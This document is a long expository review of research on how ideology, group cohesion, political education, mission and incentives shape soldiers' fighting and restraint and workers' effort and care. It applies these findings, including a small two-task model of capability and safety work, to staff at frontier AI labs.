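Believers and doubters differ in many other ways, which makes them hard to compare. Barber and Miller (2019), in *Propaganda and Combat Motivation*, partly avoided this problem by studying Nazi radio. How well broadcasts reached a district depended on things such as transmitters and terrain, which had nothing to do with how brave its young men were. German soldiers with greater potential exposure to the broadcasts were more likely to win decorations for valour, after adjusting for their social and economic background, features of their home districts such as urbanisation, and signs of how much combat they had seen.

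This is closer to an experiment than anything in the letters, and it is good evidence that propaganda affected how men fought. The finding depends on districts with good and bad reception being otherwise alike after the researchers' adjustments. They also measured whether a man could have heard the broadcasts, not whether he listened to or believed them. And officers recommended men for medals, so some medals may have gone to soldiers who talked like committed Nazis.

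For *The Devoted Actor's Will to Fight and the Spiritual Dimension of Human Conflict* (2017), the psychologist Ángel Gómez and colleagues interviewed combatants in Iraq, including Kurdish forces fighting Islamic State, and then ran online studies of more than 6,000 people in Spain. They were studying *sacred values*, which are values that a person refuses to trade for money or other material gain. For a Kurdish fighter, an independent homeland might be one.

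The researchers asked people what they would sacrifice for such a value, including their own lives and their families' welfare. They also asked whether people would give up the value or the group they felt closest to, if they had to choose. Those who put the value first were the most willing to make extreme sacrifices. The Spanish civilians answered online, which is poor evidence of what they would do. The fighters in Iraq had already risked their lives, so their answers are better evidence, but there were few of them.

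A study from Libya instead suggests that fighters are motivated by their comrades. In *Brothers in Arms* (2014), Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 members of the battalions that helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. To measure *identity fusion*, a feeling of being one with a group, they showed each man pictures of two circles, representing himself and the group, that overlapped to different degrees. They classed men who picked complete overlap as fused.

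Nearly all of the Libyan battalion members surveyed were fused with their family, their own battalion and the fighters in other battalions. Hardly any were fused with Libyans who had supported the revolution without joining a battalion. When they had to name the group they felt closest to, 45 percent of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 percent of men who had served in support roles.

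A common cause was therefore not enough to create this bond, since the civilian supporters wanted the same revolution. Friendship wasn't necessary either, because the fighters also felt at one with men in other battalions, many of whom they can't have known. Taking part seems to have mattered most. However, the survey took place after the fighting, so it cannot show whether combat strengthened the men's attachment to their battalions or whether the most attached men had gone to the front.

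### Fighting hard and behaving well

Medals, re-enlistment and readiness to die measure how hard people will fight and how much they will endure. The nearest equivalents in a lab are long hours, loyalty to the company and finished models. This research therefore supports the view that a shared ideology can make a group more productive, but it offers much less evidence about how the ideology affects conduct that matters for safety.

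Historians of the German army did study conduct, and they found that belief often made it worse. *Psychology of "comradeship" in Hitler's armies* reports Kühne's finding that the ideology of commanding officers often decided whether a unit took part in mass murder. When superiors ordered three company commanders in one infantry regiment to kill the Jews in their districts, only Sibille, a 47-year-old reserve lieutenant and teacher, refused. He replied that he would not ask decent men to do such dirty work. The ideal of comradeship was no help to a man in his position, because by that standard, whatever kept the group together was honourable, and there was little room for individual responsibility.

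The Nazi cause required these killings, so the German case can't show what people do when their cause requires them to prevent harm. The French division in Shulman's review is more useful here. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, its men refused to go back to the front line. They considered this a strike, but the army called it mutiny, and courts sentenced a few dozen of them to prison or death. In the last year of the war the same division fought aggressively and well. Its historian, Leonard Smith, attributes both the men's refusal of an order they considered a waste of lives and their later fighting to a belief in their rights and honour as French citizens.

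## Whether cohesion and political teaching improve performance or restraint

In the French division Leonard Smith studied, the same beliefs seem to have led men first to refuse an order and later to fight well. Researchers have mostly studied these two kinds of conduct separately. Those who study cohesion usually ask whether close groups perform better, while those who study political teaching in civil wars ask whether it keeps fighters from abusing civilians.

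### Friendship and performance in Iraq

In the spring of 2003, four US Army researchers went to Iraq during the fighting to find out what kept soldiers going. *Why They Fight* (Wong, Kolditz and colleagues, 2003) reused the question that Stouffer's team had asked infantrymen in the Second World War. The researchers interviewed more than 30 Iraqi prisoners, more than 40 American troops and over a dozen journalists who had travelled with American units.

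Nearly all the Iraqis said they had fought out of fear. They said Baath Party men jailed or beat soldiers suspected of leaving their units, and several had scars from earlier attempts to desert. They were loyal to their tribe or region rather than to their squad, and small groups decided for themselves when to surrender.

Many of the Americans wanted to finish the war and go home, but apart from that, their most common reason for fighting was "fighting for my buddies". Friendship made each man feel responsible for the others, and it let him stop worrying about his own safety because he trusted somebody else to watch for danger. One driver said he could keep his eyes on the road because his friend was looking everywhere else. Many also spoke of liberating the Iraqis, but some said this began to motivate them only after they met civilians who were glad to see them, so their belief in the cause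 came partly from success.

Wong and his colleagues went further and wrote that the US Army was the best in the world partly because its soldiers trusted each other so much. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin disputed this in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation In Combat?* (2006). They argued that the interviews could not show that friendship caused success, and that earlier research had found "no reliable correlation" between social cohesion and performance, as the Palm Center reports. Task cohesion did correlate with performance, and too much friendship could produce cliques that left other people resentful.

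Both sides had in mind the American law of the time, which treated openly gay soldiers as a threat to unit cohesion. Belkin ran a research centre on sexual minorities in the military, and Wong and his colleagues had advised the law's opponents to find a different argument.

The critics were right about cause and effect. The American and Iraqi armies differed in equipment, training, leadership and whether the men had chosen to serve, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of friendship. Wong's reply that he was studying motivation, not performance, is a fair defence of the interviews, but it leaves the remark about the best army in the world unsupported.

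### What the pooled studies found

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995) is a meta-analysis of 49 studies, done for the US Army. Two earlier meta-analyses, of 14 and 16 studies, had found average correlations of .32 and .364 between cohesion and performance. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. At .32, roughly 60 of every 100 groups with above-average cohesion would also perform above average, compared with 50 if cohesion made no difference. Mullen and Copper used a larger sample that included laboratory experiments, and concluded that the effect was real but small.

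Mullen and Copper also separated cohesion into liking for the other members, commitment to the task and pride in the group. Commitment to the task accounted for most of the link with performance, which supports MacCoun and his co-authors. But cause and effect may be reversed, as RAND's review warned. In studies that measured the same groups several times, good performance led to later cohesion more clearly than cohesion led to later performance. The link was also weaker when experimenters created the cohesion than when they measured existing cohesion. That would make sense if success brings groups together, but Mullen and Copper point out that experiments also tend to use strangers who meet only briefly.

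Beal, Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Cohesion and performance in groups*, repeated Mullen and Copper's analysis with newer methods and disagreed on two points. They found that liking, task commitment and pride were each related to performance. They also found that cohesion mattered more when members depended more on each other's work, whereas Mullen and Copper had found no difference.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted as performance. Beal and colleagues found that cohesion correlated more strongly with what group members did than with the results they got, and more strongly with efficiency, which takes account of the resources a group uses, than with effectiveness. Results also depend on luck and on what rivals do, so an analysis that combines results with behaviour could easily miss a modest benefit from friendship.

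*The team cohesion-performance relationship*, a much larger meta-analysis from 2021, combined 195 results. Task cohesion again predicted performance better than social cohesion did, and group pride mattered more than expected. MacCoun was therefore right about which kind of cohesion matters most, but probably went too far in dismissing friendship.

A safety mission could give a research team both commitment and pride. This evidence suggests that these would make the team modestly more efficient. They might also make its models modestly better, though this is less certain.

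### Close groups enforce their own standards

In 1951 the psychologist Stanley Schachter and his colleagues tested what happens when a close group wants its members to do less. They told some students that they would probably like their teammates, and others that they probably wouldn't. Each student then worked in a separate room, helping to make cardboard checkerboards, and received notes that seemed to come from their teammates. The experimenters had written the notes, some urging the student to speed up and others to slow down.

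When the notes asked students to slow down, those who expected to like their teammates slowed down more than the others. Requests to speed up worked about equally well on both groups. Cohesion made students more responsive to their teammates, at least to requests for less work, but it did not make them more productive in general.

Stanley Seashore found a similar pattern in 1954 among 228 work groups in a machinery factory. Members of the same close group produced similar amounts, but output varied widely from one close group to another. Close groups tended to produce more when their members felt that the company supported them.

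This may help explain why the average correlations are so small. Suppose that every loosely knit team produces 100 parts a day, while half of the close teams produce 120 and the other half 80. Close teams also average 100, so the correlation between closeness and output is zero, even though closeness has changed the output of every close team.

Armies have seen the same thing on a larger scale. *Organizational Weapons* (Kenny, 2011) cites Peter Bearman's research on Confederate soldiers, which found that units with more internal solidarity were more likely to desert as a group. Costa and Kahn found that men in similarly cohesive Union Army companies were less likely to desert. Both findings can be true, because men who trust each other find it easier both to stay together and to leave together.

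In Vietnam, close groups of soldiers sometimes spread opposition to the war, and whole units refused orders. Between 1970 and 1972, soldiers attacked their superiors with explosives in 363 known cases and possibly 118 more. Wong and colleagues, who valued friendship among soldiers highly, acknowledged that cohesion without the right norms can turn soldiers against the army's goals.

A close research team is likely to do the same with its own standards. A newcomer who skips a test will soon feel the disapproval of a team that admires people who find faults, while a team that admires people who meet deadlines will disapprove of the newcomer who asks for another week. Both teams may believe sincerely in the lab's safety mission, so to learn how cohesion affects its teams, a lab would have to look at what each one rewards and disapproves of.

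### Teaching fighters to hold back

Commanders want their soldiers to form close groups that will use violence without hesitation, but they also need those groups to refrain from some kinds of violence. Hoover Green (2016) calls this the *commander's dilemma*. Training and combat make soldiers readier to use violence in general, not only against the enemy. But armed groups that attack indiscriminately usually lose, so a commander who wants to win must control the violence he has encouraged.

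Punishment alone cannot restrain fighters, because they are often out of their commander's sight and may be frightened, exhausted or angry. In the book *The Commander's Dilemma* (2018), Hoover Green argues that fighters hold back when they understand and believe in what they are fighting for. They learn this through political education, which in her view has to explain the war's purposes in detail. She told an interviewer for Drexel University's *The Commander's Dilemma* (2019) that "yay democracy" would not be enough.

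Hoover Green studied this in El Salvador, where the left-wing FMLN guerrillas fought the government from 1980 to 1992. She looked at each force's *repertoire* of violence, the kinds it used and in what proportions, because two armies may kill equal numbers of civilians while only one of them also commits rape and torture. She expected forces with strong and consistent political education to have narrower repertoires. Her comparison of the Salvadoran groups supported this, as did an analysis of reported rape by rebel forces in many countries. She described the support as preliminary.

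The guerrillas also depended on civilians, which gave them a practical reason not to attack them, whatever their instructors taught. Abreu, in *Identity, Community, and Insurgent Restraint in El Salvador's Civil War*, stresses that the FMLN relied on farming cooperatives, Christian communities and secret village networks to recruit and survive, while the government's forces and their paramilitary allies committed the vast majority of serious abuses. Commanders who already want restraint may also be the ones who organise classes, so the classes may be a sign of restraint rather than its cause.

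A commander who depends on civilians has a motive for restraint, but he still has to get frightened young soldiers to show it. Political education may be how he does that. To separate its effect from the commander's motive, researchers would need to compare units of the same force that received different amounts of teaching. Hoover Green, in *Armed Group Institutions and Combatant Socialization*, found that training and teaching did vary within the Salvadoran groups, so such a comparison is possible in principle.

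### Political training in Colombia

*Learning How (Not) to Fire a Gun* (Oppenheim, Vargas and Weintraub, 2013) makes this comparison using a survey of 1,485 former fighters in Colombia. It studies two enemies in the country's civil war. The FARC was a Marxist guerrilla army that claimed to fight for the peasants. The AUC was a federation of right-wing paramilitary groups that set out to destroy support for the guerrillas, often by killing civilians suspected of helping them.

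The survey asked what training each fighter had received. The researchers calculated the share of these fighters with military training and the share with political training for each armed group in each department (a Colombian province) and year. For example, if 15 of the 20 FARC veterans active in a department in 1998 reported military training, the military share was 0.75. They then compared these shares with records of civilian killings between 1988 and 2005, adjusting for factors such as poverty, terrain, population and the amount of fighting.

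Military training did not reduce killings of civilians, and in some versions of the analysis it was associated with more of them. Political training was associated with fewer. FARC killed an estimated 36.1 civilians per department per year where 20 percent of its fighters had received political training, and 29.2, or 19 percent fewer, where 80 percent had. The first estimate is quite uncertain, with a range of about 28 to 44, and even the well-taught units still killed many civilians.

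With political training, estimated killings by the AUC fell from 40.6 to 32.7, again about 19 percent. The researchers had expected an increase, because the AUC's lessons seldom called for restraint and stressed wiping out support for the guerrillas. The decrease was less stable, and it disappeared when they analysed both groups together and accounted for punishment. They suggested that the AUC was a loose alliance whose teaching varied by place and changed over time.

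Alternatively, the units that held political classes may have been better organised. Their commanders may have kept records, supervised their men and controlled where they went, all of which could have reduced killings whatever the classes taught. This could also explain some of the FARC result. The AUC figures therefore count against the view that the content of an ideology alone decides how its followers behave. When Oppenheim and Weintraub revised the paper in 2015, they tested their argument on former insurgents and limited their strongest claim to groups that emphasise restraint.

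The study has other weaknesses. It compares averages for departments, so it cannot show that the fighters who attended classes were the ones who held back. Most of the FARC veterans had also left the group voluntarily, and deserters may have had different training from fighters who stayed. The study found no significant difference in training between 533 of the guerrillas who had left and 49 whom the government had captured, but the captured group is small.

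FARC units that punished more of their members also killed more civilians. Commanders may punish more often where their men behave worse, so this does not show that discipline fails. But political training was still associated with fewer killings after the researchers accounted for punishment, which gives some support to Hoover Green's view that rewards and penalties are not enough.

### Drill, ritual and loyalty to the organisation

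Some scholars think both friendship and belief get too much credit. According to Kenny, the sociologist Anthony King argued in 2006 that the everyday rituals of a professional army, especially its preparations for battle, matter far more to cohesion than affection does. On this view, soldiers who have practised the same drills can work together even if they have only just met and disagree about politics. *Combat, Cohesion, and Controversy* recounts how King's book *The Combat Soldier* grew out of a long argument with another military sociologist, Guy Siebold. Siebold held that cohesion comes from what members of a group do and experience together each day.

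King's idea suggests a way to make labs safer that depends less on conviction. A team that has rehearsed what to do when a model fails a test may stop the launch because that is the next step in the procedure, without anybody having to be brave. Dangerous industries rely heavily on such procedures.

Kenny's own theory is that an army holds together when soldiers see themselves above all as members of the army, a group larger than their squad and smaller than their nation. He thinks armies create this loyalty through training, through ritual, and by having officers and support troops take a fair share of the risk.

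He illustrates this with the German army in the Second World War and the American army in Vietnam. Both armies trained their men hard. German officers died in their thousands alongside their men, but the Americans split recruits up after basic training and sent them to Vietnam one by one, and their officers served six months in the field while the men served twelve. By 1968 only 12 percent of American servicemen had combat jobs, and combat troops despised the people in the rear.

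Kenny says that these cases make his theory plausible but do not test it. The two armies differed in many other ways. For example, the Germans executed thousands of their own men. Loyalty to the German army is also hard to separate from Nazi belief, because the army's rituals included an oath to Hitler and regular talks on National Socialism. If soldiers learned their politics through these rituals, Kenny and Bartov may be describing much the same process.

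A lab can also fail to share burdens. Suppose it asks one team to hold back a model for safety reasons, while other teams launch theirs and their managers get promoted. Members of the first team may still believe in the mission, but they will have learned that its burdens fall on them, and they may be less willing to delay next time.

Loyalty to an organisation does not guarantee restraint, however. In Kenny's account, members come to treat the organisation's goals as their own, whatever those goals are. He warns that soldiers whose first loyalty is to the army might one day act against the state. Lab employees who identify strongly with their company could similarly come to see its success as the mission, which would make them work harder but no more likely to object to a launch.

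### What the teaching has to forbid

Oppenheim and colleagues distinguish a group's ideology, which explains why it fights, from its doctrine, which explains how it should fight. The two usually match, but not always. In Peru, the Maoist guerrillas of Sendero Luminoso believed they were fighting to liberate the peasants, yet they committed atrocities against them.

The FARC taught its recruits rules as well as Marxism. One former fighter recalled being taught not to take civilians' animals or deceive them, as part of lessons on how to win their support. Such a rule is useful because a fighter who is hungry and alone can follow it without working out what the liberation of the peasantry requires of him.

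A written prohibition is of little use if commanders profit when their men break it. The AUC had rules too, including one against killing civilians without explicit orders, but its men often ignored them, and its commanders had a lot of independence and could keep property they seized. German soldiers in the Soviet Union were under even less restraint. Bartov found that their army's teaching encouraged contempt for civilians and that its officers seldom punished abuse.

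Researchers working with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reached a compatible conclusion about the laws of war. In *What Are the Roots of Restraint?*, Kaplan and Bell (2018) describe how the ICRC and six scholars spent two years studying forces that ranged from highly decentralised groups to ones embedded in their communities. The ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint* identifies socialisation, the process by which a group's members come to accept its norms and rules, as the key to restraint. Soldiers who know the law may still break it if their comrades treat it as a matter for lawyers.

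An ideology is therefore most likely to restrain people when it includes prohibitions that the organisation enforces. It is less clear how much the teaching and the enforcement each contribute. Hoover Green's work suggests that fighters need to understand the reasons for a rule, while the AUC figures suggest that an organised unit may kill fewer people even when its teaching is hostile to civilians. A lab could give staff both the rule and the reasons for it, so it would not have to choose between these explanations.

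"Make advanced AI go well" is closer to an ideology than to a doctrine. Two engineers who fully believe in it can still disagree about whether to launch a model, since one may think it needs more testing and the other that a delay would help a reckless rival. A doctrine such as "No release until the outside testers have reported" settles the disagreement, provided that managers still apply it when the testers are late.

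## How a mission changes what people work on

A rule about outside testers can settle whether a lab releases a model, but no rule covers most of a researcher's week. On an ordinary day, a researcher might choose between making a training run cheaper and looking into an odd test result, and colleagues may never notice which. Economists have studied such choices experimentally by changing what workers believe their work is for, or how much they earn per piece, and recording what the workers then do.

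### Working for a cause, and against one

During the 2012 US presidential election, Carpenter and Gong (*Motivating Agents*, 2013) paid 207 college students to address letters to Ohio voters and put them into envelopes, on behalf of either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. They had asked the students about their politics weeks earlier and then assigned them to a campaign at random, so the results contain no selection effect. Every student got $20 for 15 minutes of work, and some also got 50 cents or a dollar for each finished letter.

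Students who drew the candidate they supported finished 15.6 letters on average, 72 percent more than the 9.1 finished by students who drew the candidate they opposed. Much of that gap came from refusals. About a third of the students who drew the candidate they opposed did no work, compared with one of the 104 who drew the candidate they supported. Among students who did some work, supporters finished about 19 percent more letters.

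Opposing the mission therefore seems to have affected output more than supporting it. Carpenter and Gong had also let the students share $100 with a campaign, and treated those who kept it all as having weak preferences. Compared with this group, supporters produced 27 percent more letters and opponents 43 percent fewer. The 27 percent is probably too high, because the group with weak preferences included students working for the party they leaned against. Supporters who had shared more money with their candidate didn't finish more letters.

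*Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* found that employers with a prosocial mission could save on pay, but that people who got the mission they preferred worked no harder than people who got one at random. Most people don't mind helping a good cause that isn't their favourite. Workers may care more about whether their employer is sincere. *What drives motivated agents* found that whether the employer shared their mission mattered most to workers.

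If AI researchers behave similarly, a safety mission may raise effort mainly because few people deliberately work slowly. That helps a lab move fast but is less clearly good for safety, because researchers may be right to resist some projects.

Money made up for much of the missing conviction. Paying students per letter raised output from 6.3 letters to 11.8 among those working for the side they opposed, but only from 14.7 to 16.6 among supporters. A well-paid researcher who doubts a lab's mission might likewise build models nearly as fast as one who believes in it.

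### Quantity and care

Carpenter and Gong counted how many letters the students finished but did not separately measure how carefully they worked. Experiments on mission and effort measure quantity more often than care, much like the research on soldiers' will to fight.

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) measured how a task's stated purpose affects the amount and quality of people's work. It followed up a laboratory study, *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008), which found that people wanted higher pay to do a less meaningful version of the same simple task, such as assembling Lego. Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 online workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images for a few cents an image. They told some workers that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells, told others nothing about the purpose,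 and told the rest that nobody would keep their work.

Workers labelled more images when they were told the work had a purpose, but they were not significantly more accurate. Of those told that the images showed tumour cells, 81 percent labelled at least one image and 46 percent labelled five or more, compared with 76 and 37 percent of those told nothing. Workers who knew that their labels would be thrown away labelled almost as many images as those told nothing, but the share of cells they marked accurately was about 7 percentage points lower.

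In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, telling people that their work was useless affected their care the most. A safety researcher who expects managers to ignore a report may likewise write it carelessly, however much they believe in the mission. Accuracy also fell by about 14 points once a worker had done more than ten images. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the people who did the most images were working too fast, so a mission that raises volume could attract people who rush or encourage people to rush.

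A good cause can make some people behave worse. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired online workers to transcribe images and paid them partly in advance, so they could easily take the money and skip the work, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. Some workers learned that the company would donate to UNICEF. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports that 24 percent more workers shirked when the employer supported a good cause. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* attributes this to *moral licensing*, in which doing good in one respect makes people feel entitled to behave badly in another.

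*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found the opposite of List and Momeni's result. In a survey, full-time American workers said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good. List and Momeni's evidence is stronger because it comes from what people did with real money rather than what they said they would do. But their workers had no future with the company, and its donation had nothing to do with transcribing images. At a lab with a safety mission, the work itself is supposed to do good, so List and Momeni's result may not apply there.

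Workers may also resent a cause if their employer seems to be using it. Chicago Booth describes an experiment by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier, who asked about 3,000 temporary workers to write advertising slogans and then offered them more of the same work. Without a charity involved, 61 percent completed a second set. The share was 52 percent when the employer promised a donation to Doctors Without Borders, and lower still when the donation depended on their finishing.

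These experiments lasted minutes or hours. *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,976 white-collar employees for two years after their company began offering a workshop on finding their purpose. The researchers randomised the order in which employees were offered the workshop. Performance rose because weak performers either improved or left, so some of the gain was a selection effect. A lab that constantly talks about its mission might become more productive in the same way.

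### When only one task is easy to measure

Most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure some of them much better than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why rewarding the measurable tasks can harm the others. One of their examples is a bonus for teachers whose pupils get good test scores. A teacher can drill pupils for the test or encourage curiosity and clear writing, but the test captures only the drilling. The bonus makes an hour of drilling worth more to the teacher, who then spends less time on everything else. Similarly, a factory worker on piece rates may produce more goods by neglecting quality or machine maintenance.

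In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others more tiring. The employer can pay only for what it can measure. Suppose a school can measure drilling perfectly but other teaching not at all. The best bonus for a unit of drilling is then its value to the school minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. If drilling is worth 1 per unit, other teaching is worth 2, and each unit of drilling displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best bonus is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the school should pay a flat salary even though it can measure drilling perfectly.

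A flat salary works only if people will do some work without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume most people will. They also suggest that an employer could restrict the activities that compete for a worker's time, or give the measurable tasks to one employee and the rest to another, and offer a strong bonus only to the first. If two tasks make each other easier, rewarding one increases work on both, so the problem disappears.

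A lab can measure much of its capability work through benchmark scores, training costs and launch dates. Safety work is often harder to measure because nobody can observe an accident that a test prevented. Promotions for people who ship models may therefore draw effort away from safety, even if no manager wants that. A separate safety team, which resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's divided jobs, protects some hours for safety but may leave the people building the model with little reason to look for faults themselves.

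### Health workers in Pakistan

A mission could motivate people to do work that nobody rewards, but it could also push them further towards the rewarded task if they associate that task with the mission. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, compared the effects of a mission and a bonus in Haripur, a district of Pakistan where 710 community health workers visit rural households. The workers earn a flat salary and have little supervision, and in a typical month they visited only about a third of the homes they were supposed to.

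Khan randomly assigned the workers to groups. One group attended three monthly sessions, where they watched the district health officer describe the organisation's mission and discussed what it meant for their work. The mission was that no mother or child should go without basic health services. Another group could earn a bonus of up to 2.9 percent of their monthly salary for visiting more households. A third group had both the sessions and the bonus, and a control group had neither. Khan then surveyed ten random households in each worker's area every month, so the results don't depend on the workers' own reports.

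The table adds Khan's estimated effects to the control group's averages. The bonus rewarded only the visits in the first column.

| | Households visited | Visits to pregnant women that included an antenatal check | Visits that included screening for tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.3% | 35.9% | 36.0% |
| Mission sessions | 41.0% | 41.9% | 41.0% |
| Bonus for visits | 45.0% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
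| Both | 42.4% | 41.5% | 40.5% |

The mission increased both the number of visits and their thoroughness. The bonus increased the number by more but did not make visits more thorough. Workers who had both the mission sessions and the bonus made fewer visits than those with the bonus alone, giving up money they could have earned, and spent more time on the health of mothers and children. Bringing workers together does not by itself explain the mission's effect, since a placebo group that met only for a refresher course on skills showed no significant improvement in visits.

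However, the bonus did not reduce the unpaid checks, although multitask theory suggests it might. Workers who received it made more visits than the control group and were about as thorough on each one, so they must have done more checks in total. If workers visited pregnant women as often as they visited anyone else, multiplying the first two columns gives the share of pregnant women who received a check in a month. That share is roughly 13 percent in the control group, 16 percent with the bonus, 17 percent with the mission and 18 percent with both, so by this measure the bonus did nearly as well as the mission.

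Even a hurried extra visit from a health worker usually does some good, but rushing out an extra model may do harm. For labs, the thoroughness of each visit is therefore a more relevant measure than the number of visits, and only the mission improved it. Khan's 2025 version also reports better health among children in the communities these workers served.

This is the best evidence that a mission can increase careful work that nobody rewards. But it comes from a job in which hardly anyone could believe that skipping a check would help mothers and children. At a frontier lab, many people believe that the rewarded task, building a more capable model, also serves the mission.

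### A model of two tasks

A small model shows how much that belief could matter. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented.

A researcher chooses an amount of capability work, c, and an amount of safety work, s, neither of them negative, to maximise

U = bc + m(ac + s) − (c² + s²)/2 − gcs

Here b is the reward for capability work, including pay, promotion and the pleasure of seeing a model improve, and m is the strength of the mission. The term a is how much the researcher believes capability work serves safety, where 0 means not at all and 1 means that a unit of capability work does as much for safety as a unit of safety work. The squared terms are the burden of effort, which grows faster the more the researcher does, and g is how much the two tasks compete for time and attention.

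At the best choice, a little more of either task brings exactly as much benefit as cost. For capability work this means b + ma = c + gs, and for safety work it means m = s + gc. When both amounts are positive, solving the two equations gives

c = (b + ma − gm)/(1 − g²)

s = (m − g(b + ma))/(1 − g²)

If the formula for s gives a negative number, the researcher does no safety work and sets c equal to b + ma. With b = 1 and g = 0.5, the results are as follows.

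| Researcher | Capability work, c | Safety work, s |
|---|---|---|
| No mission (m = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Mission, and capability work does nothing for safety (m = 1, a = 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mission, and capability work is as good as safety work (m = 1, a = 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Twice as strong a mission, with the same belief (m = 2, a = 1) | 2.67 | 0.67 |

Two researchers equally devoted to the mission (m = 1) change their work in opposite ways. One cuts capability work by a third and takes up safety work. The other doubles capability work and does no safety work, but would sincerely say that all of it was for safety. Both increase their total effort, so an observer who saw only that total could not tell either of them from someone motivated by pay.

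Both formulas contain b + ma, so the belief has the same effect as a higher reward for capability work. The researcher with m = 1 and a = 1 makes the same choices as one who thinks capability work does nothing for safety but earns twice as much for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning therefore applies even at a lab that pays no bonuses, if its staff think the measurable task serves the mission.

Once a researcher is doing some of both tasks, a stronger mission increases their capability work if *a*, how much they think capability work does for safety relative to safety work, is greater than *g* (0.5 here), and reduces it if *a* is smaller. Someone who thinks capability work does only 60 percent as much for safety as safety work does will therefore do more capability work as their devotion grows. If *a* reaches 2, they will do no safety work, however devoted they are.

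Below that level, a sufficiently devoted researcher does some safety work. Doubling m from 1 to 2 raises safety work from 0 to 0.67 even when a = 1, because capability work becomes so tiring that safety work is the easier way to serve the mission. But this researcher still does four units of capability work for each unit of safety work. Mission-driven labs could therefore have both the most safety research and the fastest capability progress, so comparing them with other labs on only one of these measures would be misleading.

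A lab could also change b, the reward for capability work. If b were 0, the researcher with m = 1 and a = 1 would choose 0.67 of each task. A researcher who still receives the reward but expects no safety benefit from capability work would choose the same amounts. In this model, changing what a lab promotes people for can therefore affect their work as much as changing what they believe.

The two tasks may not compete, as executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued. If they help each other, g is negative. With g = −0.5, m = 1 and a = 0, the researcher does two units of each, and a researcher with no mission still does 0.67 units of safety work. In that case a safety mission would make people both safer and faster. It is unclear how often real projects work this way, and the answer probably differs between, say, training a model to follow instructions and checking whether it hides its intentions.

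### What the model leaves out

The model takes the researcher's belief about capability work as given, but that belief may be wrong. Suppose that each unit of capability work sets safety back by half a unit. The researcher with m = 2 and a = 1 then contributes 0.67 − 0.5 × 2.67, or about −0.67, which is worse than the −0.5 of a colleague with no mission, despite the extra safety work. If the belief is correct, the same researcher contributes 3.33, more than three times as much as the colleague. Whether a mission makes the world safer therefore depends on the true value of a, which depends partly on how rival labs respond.

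A researcher may care just as much about the mission but leave testing to the safety team, trusting them to catch any problem. If everyone does this, the safety team becomes the only check. Colleagues' approval can also make either task more or less rewarding.

Managers make many choices for researchers, such as which projects they work on, when the work is due and who gets computing power. A manager can require a safety test from someone who sees no point in it, or keep a committed researcher on capability work for a year. For those decisions, the relevant m and a are the manager's, and any pressure from investors and rivals adds to b.

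Finally, hours of safety work don't measure safety itself. A team may spend months on tests that could never have stopped a launch, while an engineer who delays a launch by a month by spending an hour reporting a fault barely changes s.

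## Who joins a lab with a safety mission, and who stays

Khan and the other experimenters assigned people to a mission at random to rule out selection effects. A frontier lab instead looks for people who already believe in its safety mission, and those people look for a lab that shares their fears. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Besley and Ghatak worked out what an employer gains from such a match.

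### Why employers want believers

In their model, an employee's effort, e, is the chance that a project succeeds, and it costs the employee e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays a fixed wage, plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. An employee who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth θ from success, which costs the employer nothing. The employee's best choice is e = b + θ.

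The employer keeps π − b from each success, so its expected gain before the fixed wage is (π − b)(b + θ). This is greatest when b = (π − θ)/2. If θ is larger than π, the employer pays no bonus. A believer therefore gets a smaller bonus and still works harder.

That changes if another company makes the employee a strong offer. The employer must then match it, and the size of the offer determines b + θ. The table shows both situations for π = 0.6, with θ = 0.2 for the believer. The strong offer is worth 0.125 more than the fixed wage, so b + θ must equal √(2 × 0.125) = 0.5.

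| | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong rival offer, employee indifferent to the mission | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| No strong rival offer, believer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Strong rival offer, employee indifferent to the mission | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Strong rival offer, believer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

When employers compete hard for workers, those who believe in an employer's mission accept lower pay from it but work no harder than anyone else. This probably applies to leading AI researchers, since several rich companies want to hire them. The lack of extra effort is consistent with experiments on job missions, in which people who got their preferred mission worked no harder. A lab could still use the savings on pay to move faster by hiring more researchers or buying more computing power.

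In Besley and Ghatak's model, "success" is whatever the employer and the employee both value. If a lab's managers count launching a model as success and a recruit counts making it safe, the two are badly matched, even if both talk about safety in the interview. Besley and Ghatak also point out that staff who came for a mission lose motivation if the organisation drifts from it, which makes such organisations conservative and hard to change. They treat this mainly as a drawback, but at a frontier lab it could protect the public, because managers who abandoned caution would lose some of their staff's effort. This protection works only if staff notice the drift and respond by slowing down or leaving.

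There is good evidence that scientists accept lower pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied biologists who had finished their doctorates and received several job offers. Employers that gave them more freedom to do science, for example by letting them publish, offered lower wages. This pattern appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. The most capable biologists tend to get both more money and more freedom, so comparing different people hides the trade-off.

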